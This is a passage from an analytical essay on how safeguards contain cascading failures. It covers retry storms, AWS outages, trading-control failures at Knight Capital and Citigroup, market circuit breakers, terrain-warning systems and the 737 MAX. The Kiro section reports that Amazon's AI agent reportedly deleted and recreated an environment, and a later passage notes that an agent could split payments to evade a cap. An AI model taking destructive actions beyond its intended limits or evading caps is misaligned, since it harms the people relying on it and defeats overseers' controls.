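Huang and colleagues reproduced this with a MongoDB database running on three servers. The client program waited three seconds for an answer and retried each request up to four times. The researchers slowed the main server for a few seconds by taking away most of its processing power.

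| Requests a second | Processing power removed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Did not recover |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovered |
| About 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovered |

In the second run, the load rose to about 20,000 attempts a second, while successful requests fell by about 90%. The database was still overloaded when the test ended, more than seven minutes after the slowdown. A nine-second slowdown, one second shorter, caused only a brief delay. A company that had the nine-second slowdown would probably record a minor problem, if it recorded anything, even though it had come close to a much larger failure.

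Huang and colleagues also derive a load below which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone:

safe load = normal capacity / largest possible amplification

Amplification here means how many times the feedback can multiply the work, including the effect of any capacity it removes. With one retry per request, the work can at most double, so a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second is safe below 500. With two retries the limit is 333, and with four it is 200. If retries are unlimited, no load is safe. A service above the limit may still survive many triggers, and companies choose to run above it because it is cheaper. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, which is ten times what it can handle.

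### Why removing one trigger is not enough

Suppose the company in the retry storm finds and removes the source of the interference. The service still receives 700 requests a second and still allows a retry, so a faulty update, a broken server or a rush of customers could start the same overload. Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues, who see the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause.

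Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, most often lasting 4 to 10 hours. They attribute at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade to failures of this kind. Engineers' errors and undetected bugs made up about 45% of the triggers. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load.

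A guardrail that stopped every careless change by an engineer, or by an agent doing an engineer's work, would therefore leave at least half of these triggers in place. This is rough evidence about coverage (c in the formula), but there is little other evidence. The reports often lack detail, so the researchers had to judge which failures were metastable. Nearly half of the incidents also had more than one trigger, and removing one might have been enough to prevent the outage.

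A repair made without considering the loop can strengthen it. In June 2014, servers in SimpleDB, an AWS database, lost contact with an overloaded coordinating service and withdrew from operation after several retries. The engineers concluded that the servers should have kept trying, so they removed the limit on retries. Unlimited retries help after a short interruption but add load during a long one. At Spotify in 2013, engineers added detailed logging of failed requests after one outage, and in the next outage the logging made each retry use more resources. Both changes are examples of added hazard (a in the formula).

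A simple bug and a feedback loop can also contribute to the same failure. Yuan and colleagues cite the AWS outage of April 2011 as a case of bad error handling, and Huang and colleagues classify it as metastable. A settings change had sent traffic to a network too small for it. Servers that lost contact with others looked for replacements and, when they found none with space, kept retrying without waiting long enough between attempts. The outage lasted almost 67 hours. Longer waits would have weakened the loop, so a simple fix can help with this kind of failure if it addresses what keeps the failure going.

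### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes an outage that lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from late on October 19 to the following afternoon, Pacific time. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Other computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. AWS constantly adds and removes equipment, so it uses software to keep these addresses up to date.

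One program writes plans that list the current addresses for DynamoDB in the region, and a second program puts the plans into effect. Three copies of the second program run in case one fails. On October 19, one copy was unusually slow and was still applying an old plan when another copy finished applying a much newer one. The slow copy had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but only at the start, so it overwrote the new plan with the old one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan as part of its routine clean-up, which removed every DynamoDB address in the region. The software could not repair this, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

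They had done so by 2:25 am, but the outage went on for almost twelve more hours:

| Affected part | What went wrong | When it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Its addresses disappeared | 2:25 to 2:40 am |
| Manager of physical servers | It could not renew its records fast enough | 5:28 am |
| Network set-up for new virtual servers | A backlog had built up | 10:36 am |
| Load balancers, which share traffic among servers | Health checks removed working equipment | 2:09 pm |

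The failure in the second row resembles the retry storm. The manager has to check each physical server every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB for this. These checks lapsed during the first fault. When DynamoDB came back, the manager had so many checks to renew that they timed out before it could finish, which created more work. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Engineers tried several measures before they limited incoming work and restarted some machines. AWS doesn't use the term metastable, but the overload fits the definition because it continued after the original fault was gone.

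A safeguard made the outage worse at the load balancers. AWS regularly tests its equipment and takes anything that seems faulty out of service. New virtual servers failed these tests because their network connections were not ready, even where the equipment was healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, which overloaded the testing system and led it to remove more capacity. At 9:36 am, engineers turned off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

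The effects reached well beyond AWS. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. But the failure was partly contained. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. The regions were not fully separate, though. Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because their logins depended on a system in Northern Virginia.

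The AWS summary mentions neither an AI agent nor a mistaken command. Deleting old plans was normal, so a guardrail that blocked only unusual actions would have allowed it. Checking at the moment of deletion whether the plan was in use would have prevented the error. The fix is simple in hindsight, but the bug appeared only when several delays coincided. Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of the failures in their sample always occur after the right sequence of events, while the rest also depend on timing, which makes them harder to find by testing.

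AWS switched off the address software worldwide until it could fix the bug and add protection against incorrect plans. It also announced three measures against spread or slow recovery:

- a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail;
- tests of how the server manager recovers, in addition to the existing tests at large scale;
- better limits on incoming work when queues grow long.

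These measures could help regardless of what triggers the next outage, but it is too early to tell whether they work. AWS publishes summaries of outages with broad and significant impact, and as of July 2026 the latest was for the October 2025 outage. At the earlier rate of 15 major outages in a decade, nine months without one would happen by chance about a third of the time.

### The Kiro disruption of December 2025

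Two months later, AWS had the 13-hour disruption in which Amazon's agent Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated an environment. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. The newspaper also reported that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require.

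Amazon blames user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". A role (a set of permissions) was broader than it should have been. Amazon says the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it.

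The two accounts are compatible, because the agent may have chosen a destructive action that the permissions allowed. In the terms used here, the agent's choice would be the mistake and the permissions would be the hazard. Narrower permissions would have prevented the disruption if they had excluded the deletion. Amazon's argument that a person could have done the same is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a person would have. Amazon also told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that, it would have to compare mistakes per task for agents and people doing similar work, and it has published no such figures.

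The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes the dispute over the cause, but its automatic classification names AI as the main cause. Anyone who counted incidents by that classification would treat a disputed cause as settled.

Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems. A second person may now notice that a role is too broad or an action too drastic. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is a reason not to rely on peer review alone.

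Amazon's retail business faced similar questions after its outages in March 2026. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that the failures reached far. The newspaper also reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon denies requiring this, so it is unclear whether the guardrail exists.

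The October and December disruptions lasted about equally long, but October's stopped many services, while December's affected a tool for viewing costs. Much of the difference came from how many other systems depended on the part that failed. An agent that deleted DynamoDB's addresses could cause an outage as wide as October's, even though its mistake might look no worse than Kiro's.

### Testing for spread before an outage

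Engineers can look for dangerous connections with fault injection, in which they deliberately switch off a server, slow it down or cut a network link, then watch whether the rest of the system copes. The MongoDB experiment is an example. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on a web application with a cache, deleting its most popular entries. At low load, the application recovered even when they emptied the whole cache. At higher loads, losing only part of it caused an overload that lasted at least an hour. Raising the time limit for each request from one second to two made the application less prone to overload, but would also make it slower to detect failed requests.

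These results show that a fault injection test has to run under realistic load. The MongoDB servers that failed at 6,200 requests a second survived the same fault at 4,200, so a test at a quiet hour would have missed the failure.

The size of the test system matters much less for the bugs that Yuan and colleagues studied. They found that 98% of the failures can occur on three computers or fewer, and that small automatic tests can reproduce 77%. Finding these failures in advance is still difficult, because most require several events, usually in a particular order. Hadoop's developers had a tool for injecting errors, and the failures in the sample are probably the ones it missed. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each error handler and working out what would make it run, instead of injecting faults at random.

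Metastable failures are harder to search for because they depend on load, time limits, retry rules, and how large the trigger is and how long it lasts. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues consider testing infeasible unless engineers first narrow down the combinations of these factors.

Testing a live service at full load can find such a failure but can also cause one. Huang and colleagues describe a peak-load test at Twitter on a busy day. As requests queued up, the service spent more time clearing unused memory, which slowed it and lengthened the queue. Engineers cut the load to more than 20% below what it had been shortly before the peak, but the share of successful requests kept falling and stayed below target until they restarted the service. Because they were monitoring the service and stepped in, the failure never came close to a full outage.

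Staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty change. Engineers apply the change to a small group of servers, watch for problems and then extend it to more. If a fault shows up in the first 1% of servers, the other 99% keep working. Staged rollout could also limit an agent's mistakes, provided the agent can't skip a stage.

However, a staged rollout limits the damage only if the fault shows up while few servers have the update. Suppose an update cuts a service's capacity from 1,000 requests a second to 600, and engineers release it over a holiday, when traffic is only 400 requests a second. Every stage of the rollout looks healthy. When traffic returns to its usual 700, all the servers already have the update, and the retry storm begins.

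On the Friday before a long weekend in July 2021, engineers at Microsoft's cloud service Azure rushed out an update that used too much processing power. Huang and colleagues think the low holiday traffic may have kept the staged rollout from detecting the problem. When normal traffic returned, it overwhelmed the service, and the outage lasted almost eight hours. This one case shows how a staged rollout can fail, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues measured how many bad changes such rollouts stop.

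## Trading algorithms and limits on erroneous orders

Traders handed routine decisions to software long before companies had AI agents. A trading algorithm is a program that places buy and sell orders according to fixed rules. It has less freedom than an agent, but like an agent, it controls real money and works faster than people can follow. US law has required guardrails on such trading since 2011, and regulators' reports on two expensive accidents detail which guardrails worked.

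### Checks before an order reaches the market

A pre-trade control is code that checks an order before a broker sends it to an exchange. Three kinds are common:

- A cap on order size stops an order that is far too large.
- A price check stops an order far from the market price, such as one for 2 shares at $2,000 when the trader meant 2,000 shares at $2.
- A cap on total exposure stops all further orders once a firm or customer has committed a set amount of money.

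The first two judge each order by itself, while the third also works when every order looks normal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order is worth only $6,000, so a size cap would probably let them all through.

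At the time, some brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges without such checks, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC ended it with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. Brokers must now have automatic controls "reasonably designed" to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. With few exceptions, they must run these controls themselves instead of relying on their customers, and they must review them at least once a year. Each firm decides where to set its limits.

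### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Eight months after the last parts of the Rule took effect, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares lost control of its own software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight Capital accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the accident back nine years:

1. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the market. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
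2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
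5. The programme opened on August 1. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and short about $3.15 billion of others, which it had sold without owning. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, a little under half of the $1 billion in California's law. The trades also distorted prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

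Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but this did not reveal the fault, presumably because no order carried the flag until the programme opened. That morning, an internal system began emailing staff at 8:01 am, before trading opened at 9:30. It sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

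Engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Returning to the previous version is normally a safe response to a bad update, but here the previous version contained the fault.

Knight had guardrails, but most acted in the wrong place. Several systems checked orders before they reached the router, and those orders were fine. The router had a price check, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The unwanted shares went into an account with a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced that limit or any limit for the firm as a whole. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen. The screen sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

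According to the SEC's figures, Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, and its positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $150 million a minute. A cap on order size would have caught few of the trades, if any. But if positions grew at that average pace, an enforced cap of $100 million on total exposure would have stopped the orders after roughly 40 seconds. If the loss had stayed in proportion to the position, it would have been about $7 million. The cap would have worked without anyone identifying Power Peg as the cause, whereas a check by a second technician would have worked only if the technician noticed the missing file.

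Knight had a similar but smaller accident ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticises this response as too narrow. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the Rule.

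### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had many more automatic controls than Knight. Two British regulators fined it for an accident that passed through several of them. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest account. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, oversees conduct in financial markets.)

On a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollar value. This created 349 orders worth $444 billion in total, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

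The trader checked the total, but a price feed was unavailable and the software had put in −1 as the price of the index. The total therefore appeared as −58,000,000, which seemed right. The missing feed also disabled a second check. A warning about the value of the whole basket appeared, but it showed only that the value could not be found. This was a small case of common-cause failure, in which one fault weakens more than one safeguard.

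The order-entry system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could. It listed the warnings from both in a single pop-up, where only the first 18 of 711 were visible without scrolling. Hard blocks produced 65 of the warnings, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates the soundness of banks. The trader dismissed all the others with one click. A last confirmation box showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Traders were used to such pop-ups, so approval fatigue may have contributed, as it does with coding agents.

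The remaining orders went to an algorithm that would sell the shares in small portions over the day. The table shows what happened to the erroneous order at each control. The percentages come from the FCA's rounded figures.

| What happened | Orders | Value | Share of the $444 billion | Share of what reached this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them at entry | 58 | $248 billion | 56% | 56% |
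| The trading system rejected them | 7 | $7 billion | 2% | 4% |
| Controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion | 37% | 86% |
| Nothing stopped them until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion | 6% | |

The system rejected the seven orders in the second row because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, which was more luck than design. Together, the automatic layers stopped about 94% of the erroneous order by value. The algorithm traded the rest slowly, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares, or 0.3% of the whole order, when the trader cancelled it after 14 minutes.

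That was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4%. The FCA writes only that the sales "coincided" with the fall, which lasted a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million. Even when 99.7% of an order is blocked, its effect on the market depends on the amount that gets through.

The FCA concludes that one more hard block, on the total value of a basket, would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the company did not introduce it in London until eleven days after the accident. Although $1.4 billion of sales accompanied a 4% fall, a $4 billion limit on size protects much better when combined with a limit on pace. The algorithm spread each order over the day, so it would have sold a $4 billion basket roughly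 47 times more slowly than the $189 billion basket it received.

Human monitoring contributed little. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. As the market fell, the covering team phoned trading desks and read the news to find out why. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader found the error by noticing a strange figure on a risk screen.

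### How limits weaken

A guardrail that works when a company installs it may not work years later. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. In March 2020, during the turmoil at the start of the pandemic, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the threshold afterwards, and in the 2022 accident the control suspended only eight orders. Four days later the company set the threshold back to 5%.

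The Prudential Regulation Authority describes other ways Citigroup's limits had failed. In 2018 an exchange rejected an order because it exceeded a limit of €20 million. To complete the customer's request, staff split it into two smaller orders, and one of them got through before the closing auction ended. A matching sale did not, so the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. An AI agent could get around a cap on single payments in the same way, by splitting a payment in two, which is a reason to cap the total as well.

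In another system, traders changed the maximum size of price quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval. Thirty-one of these changes raised the maximum.

In January 2021, engineers switched off a check in Citigroup's trading system because another system already performed it. A software bug meant that this also switched off three more controls, including one against duplicate orders. In May, a single customer order set off more than a million orders, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring missed it because it relied on alerts from the control that was no longer running. A lack of alerts can mean that nothing is wrong or that the guardrail is off, so someone has to test the guardrail by sending it an order it should block.

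### Halting the whole market

Limits at a single firm restrict the orders that firm sends, while trading halts are meant to contain the spread of a failure across the market. They stop trading in one share or a whole market once prices have moved a set distance, whatever the cause. Unlike a cap on a firm's exposure, a halt has a threshold that everyone can see approaching and react to.

The United States adopted market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20% (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Circuit breakers halted trading once before 2020 and then four times in ten days in March 2020.

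Neither of the two accidents would have triggered a market-wide halt. The European index fell by 4%, less than the first threshold, and Knight bought and sold similar amounts, which would hardly move an index. Halts in single shares are better suited to such errors. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which erroneous orders push down a share's price. Temporary halts and fixed limits on the price reduced the fall about equally well, but under the price limit, unfilled sell orders piled up and kept the price from recovering. The study's conclusion covers only single shares and erroneous orders.

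When prices fall for other reasons, a halt may speed up the fall it is supposed to stop. Investors who fear being unable to sell during the halt sell before it begins, which pushes the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a halt. With the halt, prices swing more sharply as they approach the threshold. Trading data on US index futures from 2013 to 2020 show the same pattern, but they are weaker evidence that halts cause the swings, because a market close to the threshold is usually in turmoil anyway. In the model, a halt can also help investors overall, depending on how much of the trading is irrational speculation and how much serves to share risk.

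China's experience is the best-known case against trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5% and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%, according to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt investors had a strong reason to sell before the market closed for the day. The market closed early on January 4 and again on January 7, when it was open for only 13 minutes. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reports that the government suspended the rule that evening.

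Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets* quotes a spokesman for China's securities regulator, who said that the mechanism was "not the main reason for the market slump" but had done more harm than good. Share prices might well have fallen that week without it. Research on China's limits for single shares is divided. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed down as a share approached its daily limit, especially in a fall. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found the opposite in a small group of shares near their upper limits. By one measure, this effect was six times as strong when the market-wide halt was close.

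Researchers also disagree about whether the American trading halts of March 2020 helped. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found larger price swings just after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most, and concluded that the halts helped. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet-effect model, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

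Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that suspending a share may not improve trading in that share, but in a falling market it helps keep poor trading conditions from spreading to others. The second finding is the most relevant to cascades, and a study of only the suspended share would miss it.

### What the record shows about the Market Access Rule

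Knight lacked the controls that the Rule requires, so its loss, which came after the Rule took effect, is poor evidence that those controls don't work. The loss does show that a firm can operate for months without controls that the law requires. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the Rule, but the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if the router failed.

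Fines show only the violations that regulators found. Law360's *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule* (2021) reports about $80 million in fines over the Rule's first decade and criticizes unclear standards for leaving brokers unsure what to do. An order that a control blocks never reaches an exchange, so market data can't show how many accidents the Rule has prevented.

*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* measured the Rule's effect on trading, not on accidents. The new checks delayed orders slightly and drove some strategies that depend on speed out of the market, and trading conditions improved for others. This guardrail seems to have reduced one kind of exposure, whereas auto mode may have led people to delegate more.

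Comparing large accidents before and after 2011 would not settle the matter either, because there are too few of them and other things changed in the same years. In the crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell 9.2% without triggering the market-wide halt, which then began at 10%. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) recounts that regulators later lowered the threshold. Knight's loss may also have frightened other brokers into improving their controls, whatever the law required. If large accidents have become rarer, the Rule, the new thresholds and Knight's loss could each explain part of the change.

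## Ground-proximity warnings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Guardrails' effects are easier to measure in aviation than in trading, where nobody can count the accidents that the Market Access Rule has prevented. Investigators examine almost every airliner crash and the industry counts its flights, so researchers can compare crashes per flight before and after a guardrail is introduced. Systems that warn crews of nearby terrain have one of the best records of any guardrail. On the Boeing 737 MAX, however, a function meant to protect the aircraft caused two crashes.

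### How terrain warnings work

The warnings address "controlled flight into terrain", in which a qualified crew unknowingly flies a sound aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. In *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985), Britain's Civil Aviation Authority classified 126 fatal passenger aircraft accidents from 1976 to early 1982. Of these, 48 were crashes of this kind, and they caused about 2,100 of the 6,163 deaths. A guardrail against such crashes therefore had a coverage (c in the formula) of about a third, measured by deaths.

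A terrain warning responds to the approaching ground, so it can work whether the crew has misread a chart, set an altimeter incorrectly or become lost. In this way it resembles the cap on total exposure that Knight lacked.

The engineer Don Bateman began work on the first ground-proximity warning system in the late 1960s. *Breaking the Chain*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes how it works. A radio altimeter measures the aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground directly below, and a computer sounds a warning if the ground is getting closer in a dangerous way. Over gradually rising ground, the crew might have 15 to 30 seconds to react. The system cannot detect a cliff ahead, so in that case the warning might come only a few seconds before impact. One of its checks switches off when the aircraft is ready to land, because a landing aircraft is supposed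 to approach the ground.

The second version, which appeared in the mid-1990s, compares the aircraft's GPS position with a stored map of the world's terrain. It can detect terrain ahead, show high ground on a display and keep working during a landing. The American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 had only the first version. The warning came too late, and 159 people died.

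Regulators made the systems mandatory in stages, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) and Potter's *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2006).

| Year | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1974 | First version on large US airliners |
| 1978 | First version, or a simpler altitude advisory, on smaller US commercial jets with 10 or more seats |
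| 1992 | First version on US commercial propeller aircraft with turbine engines and 10 or more seats |
| 2005 | Second version on nearly all US turbine-powered aeroplanes with 6 or more seats |
| 2007 | International deadline for a forward-looking system on larger turbine-powered aeroplanes |

### Accidents per flight

AOPA gives the rate of these crashes for large Western-built jets in two periods.

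| Region | 1965–1974 | 1995–2002 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Western Europe | 1 in 830,000 flights | 1 in 91 million flights | 110-fold |
| Rest of the world | 1 in 1 million flights | 1 in 1.6 million flights | 1.6-fold |

Flight International's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall* puts western Europe's later rate at one in 16 million. It also calls the risk there "stagnant", which fits AOPA's figure better than its own.

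The estimated improvement in the West is large but imprecise. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts about 16 million jet flights worldwide in 1995 and 23 million in 2005, so a rate of one crash in 91 million flights over eight years can rest on only one or two crashes. AOPA links the improvement to the second version of the warning, but US airlines had until 2005 to install it. Much of the decline in the crash rate must therefore have come from the first version or from something else.

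A detailed Civil Aviation Authority study of 17 crashes into high ground allows a more informative comparison, between aircraft with and without a warning system. Nine of the aircraft had no system, and two had one that the company had disabled so that all its aircraft would be alike. In 9 of these 11 cases, a warning and a correct response would probably have prevented the crash. Four aircraft had a working system. One crew had only six seconds' warning, and two others had 27 and 13 seconds but turned or levelled off instead of climbing. Too little is known about the fourth.

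Khatwa and Roelen (1997) examined 156 fatal crashes of this kind from 1988 to 1994. As Learmount reports, 75% of the 108 aircraft with known equipment had no warning system. This sounds like strong evidence for the warnings, but it depends on a missing denominator, the share of all flights by equipped aircraft. If that share is f, then

risk with warnings / risk without = (25% / f) / (75% / (1 − f)) = (1 − f) / 3f

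If equipped aircraft made a quarter of the flights, the warnings had no effect. If equipped aircraft made half of the flights, their risk was a third of that for unequipped aircraft, and if they made 90%, it was one twenty-seventh.

The FAA avoided this problem by commissioning reconstructions of past crashes. For 44 crashes of smaller turbine-powered aircraft, the researchers concluded that the first version could have prevented 33 and the second 42. Effectiveness (e in the formula) is therefore an estimated 75% and 95%, if the crew responds correctly. AOPA objected that nobody can know whether these crews would have responded correctly.

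### What else improved

Navigation, training and approach procedures also changed in the same decades. Flight International also lists more reliable engines and systems, and programmes that check recorded flight data for risky habits. From 1992, a Flight Safety Foundation task force worked to halve terrain crashes within five years. Many terrain alerts occur on approaches without electronic guidance on height, so better guidance would also have reduced crashes. In *Accident Rates*, Airbus reports that fatal terrain crashes per flight fell by 87% from the second generation of jets to the third, but attributes the drop to the combination of cockpit displays, computerised navigation and terrain warnings.

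Turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines) provide a partial test because the US required the warnings on most of them later than on jets. Allied Signal told the FAA that the risk in commercial turboprops fell by a factor of 20 to 30 after the requirement. Improvements that began with jets in the 1980s can't easily explain that drop, but the estimate comes from a company that made and sold the warning systems.

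Business aviation's record suggests that the warnings explain only part of the fall in airline terrain crashes. NBAA (2026), the trade association for business aircraft, credits the second version of the warning system with a 98% reduction in those crashes over two decades. But it also counts 38 terrain accidents and 114 deaths among turbine-powered aircraft from 2017 to 2025, even though most business aircraft have the warnings. The leader of NBAA's safety project says in AVweb's *NBAA Pushes New Effort To Curb CFIT Accidents* that the main limitation is how crews respond. Airlines' training and procedures probably explain some of their greater success in preventing these crashes.

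The clearest evidence that the warnings themselves prevent crashes comes from flights where every other safeguard had already failed. Bateman's *Has EGPWS (TAWS) helped lower the flying risk for commercial transport aircraft?* (2015) describes a Boeing 737 that was descending through cloud near Asahikawa, Japan, in 2010, under a controller's direction and below the safe altitude for the area. The crew climbed after two warnings and passed within 655 feet of a summit. By early 2007, Honeywell, which makes the second version, had counted more than 50 incidents in which that version may have prevented a crash.

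### When crews ignore the warning

In 2007 a Honeywell spokesman told AOPA that no aircraft with the second version had ever flown into terrain. Bateman, by then Honeywell's chief engineer for the system, lists four that did between 2010 and 2013. He believes the crews could have avoided three of these crashes by responding as trained. Near Jakarta, a pilot ignored warnings for 38 seconds and switched the system off because he thought its map was wrong. At Islamabad, a crew took no action for over a minute.

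False alarms make this more likely. The first version produced so many that crews often ignored it or lost time deciding whether to believe it. Around 2005, according to FlightGlobal, British crews could expect about 26 alerts per million flights from terrain warning systems, and false alerts were seven times as common as genuine ones. The regulator feared that crews would react more slowly. Still, people can take a usually false warning somewhat seriously if they seldom hear it, and 26 per million is one alert in about 38,000 flights. Users of coding agents may answer dozens of prompts in a day.

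A false alarm also does little harm, since the crew just makes an unnecessary climb. The Boeing 737 MAX had a protective function that did far more harm when it received wrong information.

### How MCAS caused two crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. The angle at which the wing meets the air is called the angle of attack, and when it is high, the engines help push the nose up. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

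The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) traces how the function became more dangerous during development. It first acted only at high speed, required two kinds of evidence and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. The final version could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time and relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. A false reading could then start a cycle:

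1. The sensor reported an angle that was much too high.
2. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about nine seconds.
3. The pilots used switches on the control column to bring it back up.
4. Five seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 near Jakarta. Indonesia's investigators found in their final report (2019) that the sensor, a replacement, was wrong by about 21 degrees. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control, and all 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. That crew did not report everything that had happened, so the next crew did not know what to expect.

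Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew also switched off the motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail's manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The ground-proximity system had sounded in this cockpit too, but the warning could not help because the crew were unable to climb.

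Ethiopia's final report (2022) attributes the crash to repeated MCAS commands. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was central, but criticised the report for saying too little about the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at high power. The two countries' investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed, but MCAS needed a second sensor in either case.

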